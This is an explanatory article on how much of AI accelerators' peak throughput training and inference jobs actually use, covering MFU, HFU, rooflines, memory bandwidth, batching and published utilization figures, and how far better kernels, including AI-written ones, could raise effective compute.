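# Unused accelerator throughput and AI-written kernels as a source of effective compute

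## Peak throughput, achieved throughput and effective compute

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Makers rate a chip by its peak throughput, the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) it would carry out if its arithmetic units worked on every clock cycle. Real jobs fall well short of that. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) give 35 to 50% of peak as the healthy range for training a model, and report an average of about 20% across a group of NVIDIA's own clusters. Better software can recover part of the unused capacity, which has already been bought and installed, and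 AI systems have begun to write that software.

### Inside the chip

NVIDIA's H100 is no longer the newest accelerator, but its figures are public and it makes a convenient example. It contains 132 processors called streaming multiprocessors. Each has general-purpose arithmetic units and, beside them, matrix units that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. In one clock cycle a streaming multiprocessor can do 4,096 FLOP on 16-bit numbers in its Tensor Cores, against 256 FLOP on 32-bit numbers in the general-purpose units. The clock of the Tensor Cores runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, so the peak is

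$$132 \times 4{,}096 \times 1.83 \text{ billion} \approx 989 \text{ trillion FLOP/s},$$

or 989 teraFLOP/s. The product page from NVIDIA lists 1,979 for the same 16-bit arithmetic. That doubled figure holds only for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros, and utilization calculations normally start from the lower one.

The matrices sit in high-bandwidth memory, which on the H100 holds 80 gigabytes and delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. The processor also has a much smaller and faster memory on the chip itself. On Google's TPUs, this on-chip memory supplies the matrix unit about 22 times as fast as high-bandwidth memory does, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. To multiply two large matrices, the chip copies a chunk of each from high-bandwidth memory into on-chip memory, feeds the chunks through the matrix unit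 and writes the result back. A good program overlaps these steps, fetching the next chunks while the matrix unit works on the current ones, because the unit sits idle whenever chunks arrive late.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so they are split across chips that exchange data over links. These links are even slower than the chips' memory. On Google's TPU v5p, one axis of links carries about a twenty-fifth as much data per second as the high-bandwidth memory.

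How well all this traffic runs depends on the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, or several fused ones, on an accelerator. Two kernels can compute the same matrix product at different speeds because they cut the matrices into different tiles or fetch them in a different order. Tile size also matters because most kernels use tiles of fixed size and fill the incomplete ones at the edges with zeros, which the chip then multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues found that this wasted 2 to 3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices, but could waste more than 50% for matrices under 512 numbers on a side.

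Researchers usually write their models in Python and leave the choice of kernels to other software. A library may pick ready-made kernels, or a compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, may generate new ones. The XLA compiler, described in Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*, analyses the whole program and fuses operations, which can save trips to memory.

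### Measuring what a job achieves

The usual yardstick is model FLOP utilization (MFU): the FLOP/s that the model's mathematics requires at the observed speed, divided by the peak of all the chips in use. For training a language model a short formula comes close:

$$\text{MFU} \approx \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

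Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. About four more occur on the backward pass, when the training program calculates how to correct the parameters.

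*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), for example, timed a model of 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, on 64 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. One training step covered 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens and took 13.75 seconds, which is about 9,530 tokens per second. Training at that rate required 6 × 175 billion × 9,530, or roughly 10,000 teraFLOP/s. The 64 chips had a combined peak of about 20,000 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU was 50%.

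The figure in the paper is slightly higher, 51.4%. The rule of six leaves out attention, the operation in which a token draws on other tokens in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes attention by adding 12 × layers × hidden width × sequence length to the count for each token, a method from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model. With the 96 layers and hidden width of 12,288 in this example, the estimate becomes 51.5%.

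Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all the arithmetic the hardware performs, including repeated work, whereas MFU counts only the arithmetic the model requires. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them may take more memory than the chips have, so engineers often discard them and compute them again. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, or about a third more arithmetic. Confusing HFU with MFU can hide the throughput lost to this recomputation.

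In the 175-billion-parameter experiment, full recomputation made each training step take about a third longer, 18.13 seconds instead of 13.75. That works out to an MFU of about 39%, but the HFU would have been about 52%, close to the 52.8% of the faster version, which recomputed only a small part. The two runs would therefore have looked equally efficient by HFU, so MFU is the better measure of how much useful work a stock of chips can do.

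Published figures sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run whose reported MFU went from 26% to 33% once the FLOP count included recomputation; by the definition above, 26% was the MFU and 33% the HFU. They also found miscounted FLOPs. One 288-chip job looked like one of the best in the fleet, with a reported MFU of 54%, but the training software had counted parts of the model as working on full-width data when they worked on a compressed version. The corrected figure was 18%. An MFU reported without its FLOP count deserves some suspicion, particularly for a new kind of model.

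The "GPU utilization" that standard monitoring tools display is a different and much less informative measure. *Understanding NVIDIA GPU Performance*, a 2023 blog post, gives NVIDIA's definition as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running. It doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel used. Slides by Facebook engineers, hosted by NVIDIA, give the extreme case of a single-thread kernel that runs continuously and registers 100% utilization while using perhaps 0.1% of the GPU's resources. A data centre's GPUs can therefore show 100% utilization while most of their arithmetic capacity is unused.

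### Two limits on what a faster kernel can do

Some of the missing throughput is beyond the reach of any kernel, because the chip cannot fetch data fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the limit into one line:

$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. (Williams and colleagues called it operational intensity and counted only traffic to main memory.) The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, in which attainable throughput rises with arithmetic intensity and then levels off at the hardware's peak. Kernels under the slope are memory-bound, and those under the flat part are compute-bound. On an H100, the two parts meet at about 295 FLOP per byte (989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s).

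A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. With 16-bit numbers, each pair requires reading four bytes and yields two FLOP, an intensity of half a FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100's memory bandwidth limits it to about 1.7 teraFLOP/s, less than 0.2% of peak. A better kernel for the dot product alone can't exceed this limit as long as the numbers have to come from high-bandwidth memory.

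Matrix multiplication escapes because it uses each number many times. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works out the case that matters most, a batch of B tokens passing through a D-by-F matrix of parameters, again in 16-bit numbers:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{2BDF}{2BD + 2DF + 2BF} \approx B \quad \text{when } B \text{ is much smaller than } D \text{ and } F$$

The intensity is roughly the number of tokens that the chip processes together. With 30 tokens, an H100 can reach at most about 100 teraFLOP/s, a tenth of its peak. The job becomes compute-bound at around 300 tokens. Training processes thousands of tokens at once, well above that threshold, but a chatbot producing its answer one token at a time may fall below it.

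The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. Suppose two chips each do half of a matrix multiplication and then exchange partial sums. With the textbook's TPU figures, the dimension along which they split the matrices must exceed about 8,750 before the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange. Below that, the link limits throughput. Google Cloud's current tuning guide for its Ironwood chip, *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations*, advises engineers to work out arithmetic intensity before deciding how to divide a model among chips.

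Software can help when a program falls short of the roofline. Williams and colleagues drew lower ceilings under the roof, each marking the limit for a program that lacks a particular optimization. Their AMD test machine had a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s, but code that neither used its parallel instructions nor balanced additions against multiplications could reach only 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak. New chips can also open new gaps between peak and achieved throughput. The AMD machine's successor had about four times the peak but the same memory bandwidth, so the intensity needed for full speed rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and some kernels that had been compute-bound became memory-bound.

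The other limit concerns the rest of the job. Amdahl's law, which computer architects first used for parallel machines, says that if a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose an attention kernel takes 20% of each training step and somebody doubles its speed. The step then takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its former time, an end-to-end speedup of 1.11. A tenfold kernel speedup would give 1.22. Even a kernel that took no time would give only 1.25, because the other 80% of the step would take just as long as before. Headlines about AI-written kernels tend to give the kernel speedup, s, but often omit the kernel's share of the original step time, f, which is also needed to work out the gain in effective compute.

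### Effective compute, and how far utilization can carry it

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns it into capability. Part of that efficiency is algorithmic: a better training method may reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Another part is utilization, which governs how many useful FLOP each chip delivers per second. For a fixed set of chips,

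$$\text{useful FLOP/s} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak} \times \text{MFU}.$$

MFU is a factor in this product, just as the number of chips is. If a company training on 100,000 H100s had its engineers or AI systems raise MFU from 35% to 50%, it would train as fast as if it had bought another 43,000 chips and kept MFU at 35%. At NVIDIA's stated maximum of 700 watts per H100, those extra chips could draw 30 megawatts, not counting cooling.

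Raising utilization is an appealing route to fast AI progress because it needs no new hardware. More chips require factories, and more data centres require power stations and grid connections, all of which take years. A new kernel is code, so once it works its owner can copy it to every chip of the same type. Some gains come from very small changes. Pedersen and colleagues describe a team training a robotics model on 256 H100s that had left a debugging option switched on; removing it raised the hardware's measured utilization by a factor of 2.5. If AI systems could quickly find many such gains, the existing stock of chips would do the work of a larger stock. The central question about this source of compute is how much it could add and how quickly. The answer also matters for takeoff models, the quantitative models of how fast AI improves once AI does much of AI research.

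MFU cannot exceed 100%, so throughput on the same chips can rise by at most a factor of 1 divided by the present MFU. This headroom is a factor of five for a job at 20%, a little under three at 35%, and two at 50%. The practical headroom is smaller because, according to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 can usually achieve only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak. One reason is that the chip limits its clock speed to control power and heat. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, these controls held the clock to an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, 74% of the 1.83 billion used to calculate the official peak. If 80% is the realistic maximum, a job at 35% can speed up by a factor of about 2.3, a little more than one doubling.

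The ceiling applies to a given model at a given numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number. Coarser formats raise the peak, so a job can become faster while its MFU falls. MFU can also rise without the job getting faster. In a 6,144-chip training run that Pedersen and colleagues followed, engineers at times switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone. Throughput per chip stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the peak in its denominator had dropped.

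## Where training runs lose throughput

A training run repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the cluster runs the model forward and backward over a batch of text, combines the corrections the chips calculated, and updates the parameters. The chips work in lockstep, so a delay on one holds up all the others.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the timing of one such step in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The step took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. The chips had no work scheduled for 2.1 of those seconds and spent another 0.3 updating parameters. The forward and backward passes filled the rest. MFU was 44%, and eliminating all the idle time would have raised it only to 49%, so most of the lost throughput was lost while the chips had work scheduled.

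### Losses inside the step

Between its matrix multiplications, a model normalizes numbers, applies simple functions to them and adds results together. These operations perform few FLOP per byte moved, so they are memory-bound. They add almost nothing to the FLOP count in MFU, but they take time. NVIDIA's report on its training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), puts matrix multiplication at about 70% of execution time for Meta's Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Fused kernels reduce the rest of the execution time.

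Communication between chips takes up more time. Engineers usually divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, which then add up their partial results. In the *Megatron-LM* design (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), the chips do this four times per layer in every training step. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients before updating the model.

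Software can hide much of this traffic by sending data while the chip computes. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance used this technique, along with other changes, to raise the MFU of a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs from 47.7% to 65.3%. Overlapping communication with computation contributed 6.2 of those 17.6 percentage points. Changes to the model or the training recipe, such as restricting attention to nearby tokens and using a larger batch, contributed another 8.6. Faster kernels for individual operations contributed 1.7 points, a speedup of about 3%. This figure slightly understates the role of kernels, because some of the overlap required splitting matrix multiplications into chunks that could run alongside the transfers.

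A poor kernel can also slow communication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained a 501-billion-parameter model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. A normalization kernel occupied so many streaming multiprocessors that the communication kernels running alongside it had too few. Reflection's engineers replaced the normalization kernel and cut the step time by 10%.

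Throughput also depends on which GPUs exchange data. Each of Reflection's GPUs could send about 900 gigabytes per second to others in its rack, but only 50 to GPUs in other racks, so the engineers kept the heaviest exchanges inside a rack. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), placing a job at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make the job two to three times slower.

Pipeline parallelism, which assigns successive layers to successive groups of chips, needs less communication but leaves gaps called bubbles. At the start of a step, the group with the last layers waits for the first results to reach it. At the end it waits again while the backward pass returns to the first layers. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into micro-batches, so that different groups can work on different ones. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle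 to working time as

$$\text{bubble ratio} = \frac{P - 1}{V \times M}$$

where P is the number of groups, M the number of micro-batches, and V the number of separate slices of the model that each group holds. With 8 groups, 32 micro-batches and one slice each, the ratio is 7/32, or 22%. Six slices reduce it to 3.6%, at the price of more transfers.

Bubbles grow when a company adds chips without enlarging the batch, because each copy of the model then gets fewer micro-batches. Jiang and colleagues kept the batch at 6,144 sequences while going from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs, and MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2%. If each sequence was one micro-batch, the bubble ratio rose from 0.9% to 3.6% according to the formula, which explains less than half of the slowdown. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to less computation per unit of communication. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a larger drop for a 352-billion-parameter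 model, from 32.5% to 27.9% MFU as its cluster grew, and attributes it to bubbles.

That model was a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that makes most of these losses worse. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by NVIDIA's count but uses only 37 billion per token. The chips still have to store all 685 billion, and they do far less arithmetic per token, which leaves less computation to overlap with communication. Because the experts sit on different chips, every MoE layer has to send tokens between chips and collect the results. NVIDIA's engineers found that without optimization, this exchange could take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. Even after optimization, sorting the tokens added about 9% to a layer's time.

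The load can also be uneven. If the experts on one chip receive twice the average number of tokens, that chip takes roughly twice as long and the others wait for it. Even when the router balances the load perfectly, each expert gets a small share of the batch, and small matrix multiplications use the chip inefficiently.

CPUs cause delays too, since they load the data and launch every kernel. MoE models need more launches for the same number of FLOP, and a GPU can sit idle between launches. Jiang and colleagues found that MFU fell gradually over a run and traced the decline to irregular pauses in the software, including garbage collection, in which Python frees memory it no longer needs. Machines paused at different times, and each pause made the others wait. Reflection avoided this by making every machine collect garbage at the same time, every 50 steps. Some machines are also slower than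 others. ByteDance found hosts that took about 10% longer for the same computation, and removing them improved MFU by about 0.7%.

Heat and power limits also reduce throughput. Meta saw Llama 3's training throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speed in the midday heat. The controls that hold an H100 below its rated clock speed under sustained load reduce throughput far more. This loss lowers MFU, but no change to the training software could recover all of it.

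### Failures and restarts

All these losses lower MFU by lengthening the step. Failures mostly leave MFU unchanged, because engineers usually calculate it over the steps a run completes. Engineers track failures with goodput, which Reflection defines as the share of elapsed time spent on steps that remain in the final run. When a chip fails, the software has to detect the fault, find a replacement, restart the job and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The run then repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

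Training runs on large clusters are interrupted several times a day. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *TrainMover* (2024) cites mean times to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, so failures were about three times as frequent with sixteen times as many GPUs.

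Good recovery software reduces the time lost to failures. Meta and ByteDance both report more than 90% effective training time, a measure close to goodput, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% for a later ByteDance system over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Earlier runs did worse, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions one that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but took about 57.

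Reflection's steady MFU was 21%, but after each restart the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. With 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, this lowered average MFU to 18%. Goodput was 77%, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. As a result, only about 14% of the chips' 16-bit peak over the whole period went into the finished model (18% × 77%). For the final fifth of the steps, the engineers relaunched the job with better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, among other fixes. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, a 26% gain in training speed that would not appear in a comparison of steady MFU.

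Neither measure includes chips outside the job. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work. In *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters*, Costello (2025) estimates how much of a company's total GPU time goes into released models. His estimates for Meta range from 3% to a little over 10%. He guessed how many chips Meta was using and counted experiments as waste, so his estimates are a poor guide to what better code could recover.

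### The published record

The oldest figure in the usual comparison is Shoeybi and colleagues' 30%, which they measured on a single V100 chip, so it includes no communication between chips. When they trained a larger model on 512 of these chips, each delivered 29.5 teraFLOP/s, about 23% of peak. Two years later, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reported 52% on 3,072 GPUs. Their formula for training time, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reproduces, counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token, while MFU counts 6. The extra 2 are recomputation, so the comparable MFU is probably nearer 39%.

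The table lists these alongside later runs. Its entry for Google's PaLM comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU but no percentage, so the table's 39% assumes that the GPUs were H100s.

| Run | Chips | MFU against 16-bit peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% | Shoeybi and colleagues |
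| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 V100s | about 23% | Shoeybi and colleagues |
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 3,072 GPUs | about 39% (52% with recomputation) | Narayanan and colleagues |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% | *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | Jiang and colleagues |
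| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,000 to 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V3, reported 2025 | 2,048 GPUs | 39–44% | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | about 39% | Meta |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The range for DeepSeek-V3 comes from two ways of calculating utilization for the same run. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the attention matrix is unnecessary. Counting the whole matrix gives a utilization of 44%, and counting only the necessary half gives 39%. Differences of a few points between companies may therefore come only from how they count.

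That explanation doesn't account for an MFU as low as Beam's 21%. Reflection left attention out of its FLOP count, but attention made up only about 2% of the FLOP in that phase. The omission matters more for Beam's later training on long texts, where the reported MFU was 13.7% and then 7.7%.

### Why some say 40% and others 20%

Meta trained Behemoth in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones such as BF16, so its peak doubles, and the same speed gives two percentages:

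$$\frac{390}{989} \approx 39\% \text{ of the BF16 peak}, \qquad \frac{390}{1{,}979} \approx 20\% \text{ of the FP8 peak}.$$

Costello gives 40% as typical utilization and 20% for MoE models trained in FP8. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of an essay by the company's head of kernels, cites "~20%" for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 as evidence that current chips are badly underused. Useful work per GPU hardly changed in the year between Llama 3 (about 405 teraFLOP/s) and Llama 4 Behemoth (390), so the drop from Llama 3's 41% utilization to about 20% doesn't mean that each GPU did half as much useful work.

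The BF16 figure is right for comparing useful work across runs. The FP8 figure is a better guide to how much more the chip could deliver, but it overstates this if part of the model stays in 16 bits. If a fifth of the FLOP were in BF16, for example, the best possible speed would be about 1,650 teraFLOP/s, and Behemoth would have reached 24% of it.

Lower precision makes the choice of denominator even more important. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the BF16 peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%. Sources also use different BF16 peaks for the newest chips. The paper uses 2,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU for a 72-GPU system, whereas Reflection used 2,250 for its own.

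### Why MFU has stayed roughly flat

MFU on large clusters roughly doubled from its 2019 level and has since mostly stayed between 38 and 55%, with Beam well below that range. This plateau is one reason some commentators expect systems software to yield a gain closer to 2x than 20x. But engineers worked hard on efficiency throughout those years, and their gains largely offset other changes that would have lowered MFU.

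Growth in cluster size can hide improvements in training software. In ByteDance's tests, the older Megatron-LM software reached 53.0% model FLOPs utilization on 256 GPUs and 41.2% on 12,288. MegaScale reached 55.2% on the larger cluster, where it trained 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Comparing only Megatron-LM on the small cluster with MegaScale on the large one would show a gain of about two percentage points.

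Chips also became harder to keep busy. Peak 16-bit throughput rose about 17-fold from Shoeybi and colleagues' V100 to Reflection's GB300, while the bandwidth of the fast links between neighbouring GPUs rose only sixfold, from 300 gigabytes per second to 1.8 terabytes per second, though the GB300's links connect more GPUs. Memory bandwidth also grew more slowly than throughput. NVIDIA rated the V100's memory at 0.9 terabytes per second, so a kernel needed about 145 FLOP per byte to reach full speed, compared with 295 on an H100. Over the same years, developers moved to MoE models, which do less arithmetic per byte moved.

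The same record can also be read more favourably, because holding MFU level through several moves to new chips was an achievement. Useful throughput per chip rose from 39 teraFLOP/s on the single V100 to about 405 on Llama 3's H100s, even though Meta had some 16,000 chips working together. Most of that tenfold increase came from the hardware, whose peak throughput rose by a factor of 7.6, but kernels don't carry over to new chips automatically. When Reflection moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, its engineers found that an attention kernel gave incorrect results for the model's existing dimensions, and they changed the model to suit the kernel.

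This reading seems mostly right about the past. If a company improved its software while keeping the same chips, cluster and model, nothing would offset the gains, and MFU would rise. The flat historical trend therefore understates what software optimization, including by AI, can add to an existing stock of chips, but it doesn't show how much improvement is still possible.

### How high MFU could go

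The figures above imply a rough ceiling on MFU for a dense model (one without experts). If matrix multiplications take 70% of the time and run at the 80 to 85% of peak that an H100 can usually achieve, they contribute 56 to 60% MFU. Attention adds a few points. Speeding up memory-bound operations would raise the 70% share, but they can't take zero time, and the last exchange of corrections in a step has no computation left to overlap with. Larger batches would shrink the bubbles and the share of time spent on communication, but beyond some size they make the model learn less from each token.

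ByteDance's 65.3% on 256 GPUs is the highest MFU among these published results, and it required changes to the model. If 60% is a reasonable target for a large dense run, Llama 3, which reached 41%, could have trained about 1.5 times as fast on the same chips at the same precision.

MoE models on new hardware may have more room for improvement. At 21% of peak, Beam's GPUs each delivered about 470 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA reports 1,233 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 2.6 times as much, in a benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of chip. Better code could not close the whole gap, because the models differ and NVIDIA's framework supports 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which Reflection mostly didn't use. Still, Beam's 2026 production run left far more of its hardware's throughput unused than the older dense runs did.

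## Where inference and reinforcement learning lose throughput

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Large dense pretraining runs reach around 40% of a chip's peak 16-bit throughput, but Together AI says utilization in inference is often in the single digits. Taken at face value, 5% utilization would leave room for a twentyfold speedup. Faster kernels could recover only a small part of that, because chips doing inference spend much of their time waiting for memory.

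### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Prefill applies each of the model's weights to hundreds or thousands of tokens at once, so it is usually compute-bound, like training. Decode must fetch the weights from high-bandwidth memory again for every token.

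By the roofline arithmetic above, a chip that decodes for B users at once performs about B FLOP per byte of 16-bit weights. An H100 needs about 295 to be compute-bound, so

$$\text{highest possible share of peak} \approx \frac{B}{295}.$$

With one user that is 0.3% of peak, and with 64 users it is 22%.

The key-value cache lowers these figures. For every token in a conversation, attention computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and the server stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers wide, so one token of text takes up

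$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 328 \text{ kilobytes}.$$

Sixty-four users with 4,096 tokens each would have 86 gigabytes of cache, in addition to 140 gigabytes of weights. The users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chips must read all 64 caches at each step. This lowers the ceiling from 22% to about 14%.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) measured prefill and decode on an H100 with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the main matrix multiplications, the arithmetic units averaged 92% of their maximum throughput during prefill and 7.9% during decode, when one to eight users shared the chip. Memory ran at about 64% of its maximum during decode.

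Even 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes at least 64 rows. Each user fills one row, so with a single user the other 63 contain zeros. In one such kernel, the counter showed 6.9% of peak, but useful arithmetic was only about 0.1%. Tiling the matrices differently would not recover the difference, because the chip would still be waiting for the weights.

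### Memory-bandwidth utilization

MFU is the wrong yardstick for decode. With one user, a kernel that used all of an H100's memory bandwidth would have an MFU of 0.3%, and nobody could improve it without changing the batch, the model or the precision. Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, in *LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, propose measuring the share of peak memory bandwidth that the job achieves, which they call model bandwidth utilization (MBU):

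$$\text{MBU} = \frac{\text{bytes of weights} + \text{bytes of cache}}{\text{time per output token} \times \text{peak memory bandwidth}}$$

For example, a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 14 gigabytes of weights. If a chip takes 14 milliseconds to generate each token, it reads those weights at one terabyte per second. On a chip rated for two terabytes per second, that is a model bandwidth utilization (MBU) of 50%.

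Agarwal and colleagues measured about 60% bandwidth utilization on a pair of H100s serving a single user. *SLIM* (2026) found that decode under heavy load used close to 80% of the available read bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100%. With the same batch size and precision, better kernels could make decode at most 1.6 times as fast if it already uses 64% of the bandwidth, and at most 1.25 times as fast if it uses 80%.

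Less carefully tuned software leaves more throughput unused. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for a single user, as a robot might. In the main test, an H100 reached only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while an L4, a cheaper chip with about an eleventh of the bandwidth, reached 81%. The H100 lost part of its throughput waiting for the CPU to launch each kernel. Chen removed most of this delay with CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of kernels and launches them together. This made decode 1.26 times as fast on the H100 but only 1.03 times as fast on the L4. Data-centre serving software generally uses CUDA Graphs already, so the 27% figure is a poor estimate of how much room for improvement remains there.

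MBU doesn't measure how well the links between chips are used. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) cites evidence that communication can account for more than 20% of inference latency. Most of its 87 test problems, taken from real codebases, were limited by the links, and the standard communication code ran far below the speed the links allow.

### What serving systems do about it

Batching, or decoding for many users at once, brings the largest gain. The table gives the best case for Llama 2 70B on four H100s, with 4,096 tokens of text per user. In this case, the chips use all their memory bandwidth and lose no time to communication.

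| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 ms | 95 | 95 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 12.1 ms | 83 | 1,330 | 5% |
| 64 | 16.9 ms | 59 | 3,800 | 14% |

Going from one user to 64 multiplies the output by 40, and each answer takes 1.6 times as long. Measured gains are smaller. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the batch to 64 on an older A100, throughput rose 14-fold and latency fourfold. Their prompts were eight times as long as the answers, however, so prefill, which gains little from batching, made up much of the work. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) increased the batch for a small model to 256 and got 33.8 times the throughput. They traced the shortfall mainly to attention, which stayed memory-bound because each request has its own cache, even as larger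 batches raised the arithmetic intensity of the matrix multiplications.

Answers vary in length, and a simple server holds each batch until the longest answer is finished. Continuous batching admits a new request as soon as any answer in the batch ends. Agarwal and colleagues credit it with 10 to 20 times the throughput of servers that group requests on arrival.

MoE models need much larger batches than dense models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but different tokens go to different experts, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that a large batch may require loading nearly all 671 billion. The chips then need about 18 times as many tokens (671 ÷ 37) as with a dense model to do the same arithmetic per byte. To address this, DeepSeek spreads the experts over many GPUs, so that each expert serves users from the whole group.

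Memory also limits batch size, since every user's cache has to fit. Early serving systems reserved space for the longest answer a user might get, and most of it stayed empty. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, introduced paged caches, which allocate memory in small blocks as the text grows. Because the space isn't reserved in advance, a server can run out of blocks halfway through an answer and have to suspend some requests, making those users wait.

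Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share a chip. If a long prompt arrives during decoding, the other users' answers stall until its prefill is done. Some servers avoid this by processing the prompt in chunks alongside the decoding, and others run the two phases on separate chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports results for separate chips on a 96-H100 system. Each eight-GPU prefill machine processed 52,300 input tokens per second, and each decode machine generated 22,300 output tokens per second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, and leaving out attention, that is about 49% of the 16-bit peak in prefill and 21% in decode. Decode can therefore use well over 10% of the peak, at least in a benchmark with a steady supply of requests. However, separating the phases means that the system must send each cache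 from one machine to another before decoding starts, and one group of chips may sit idle if the mix of long prompts and long answers changes.

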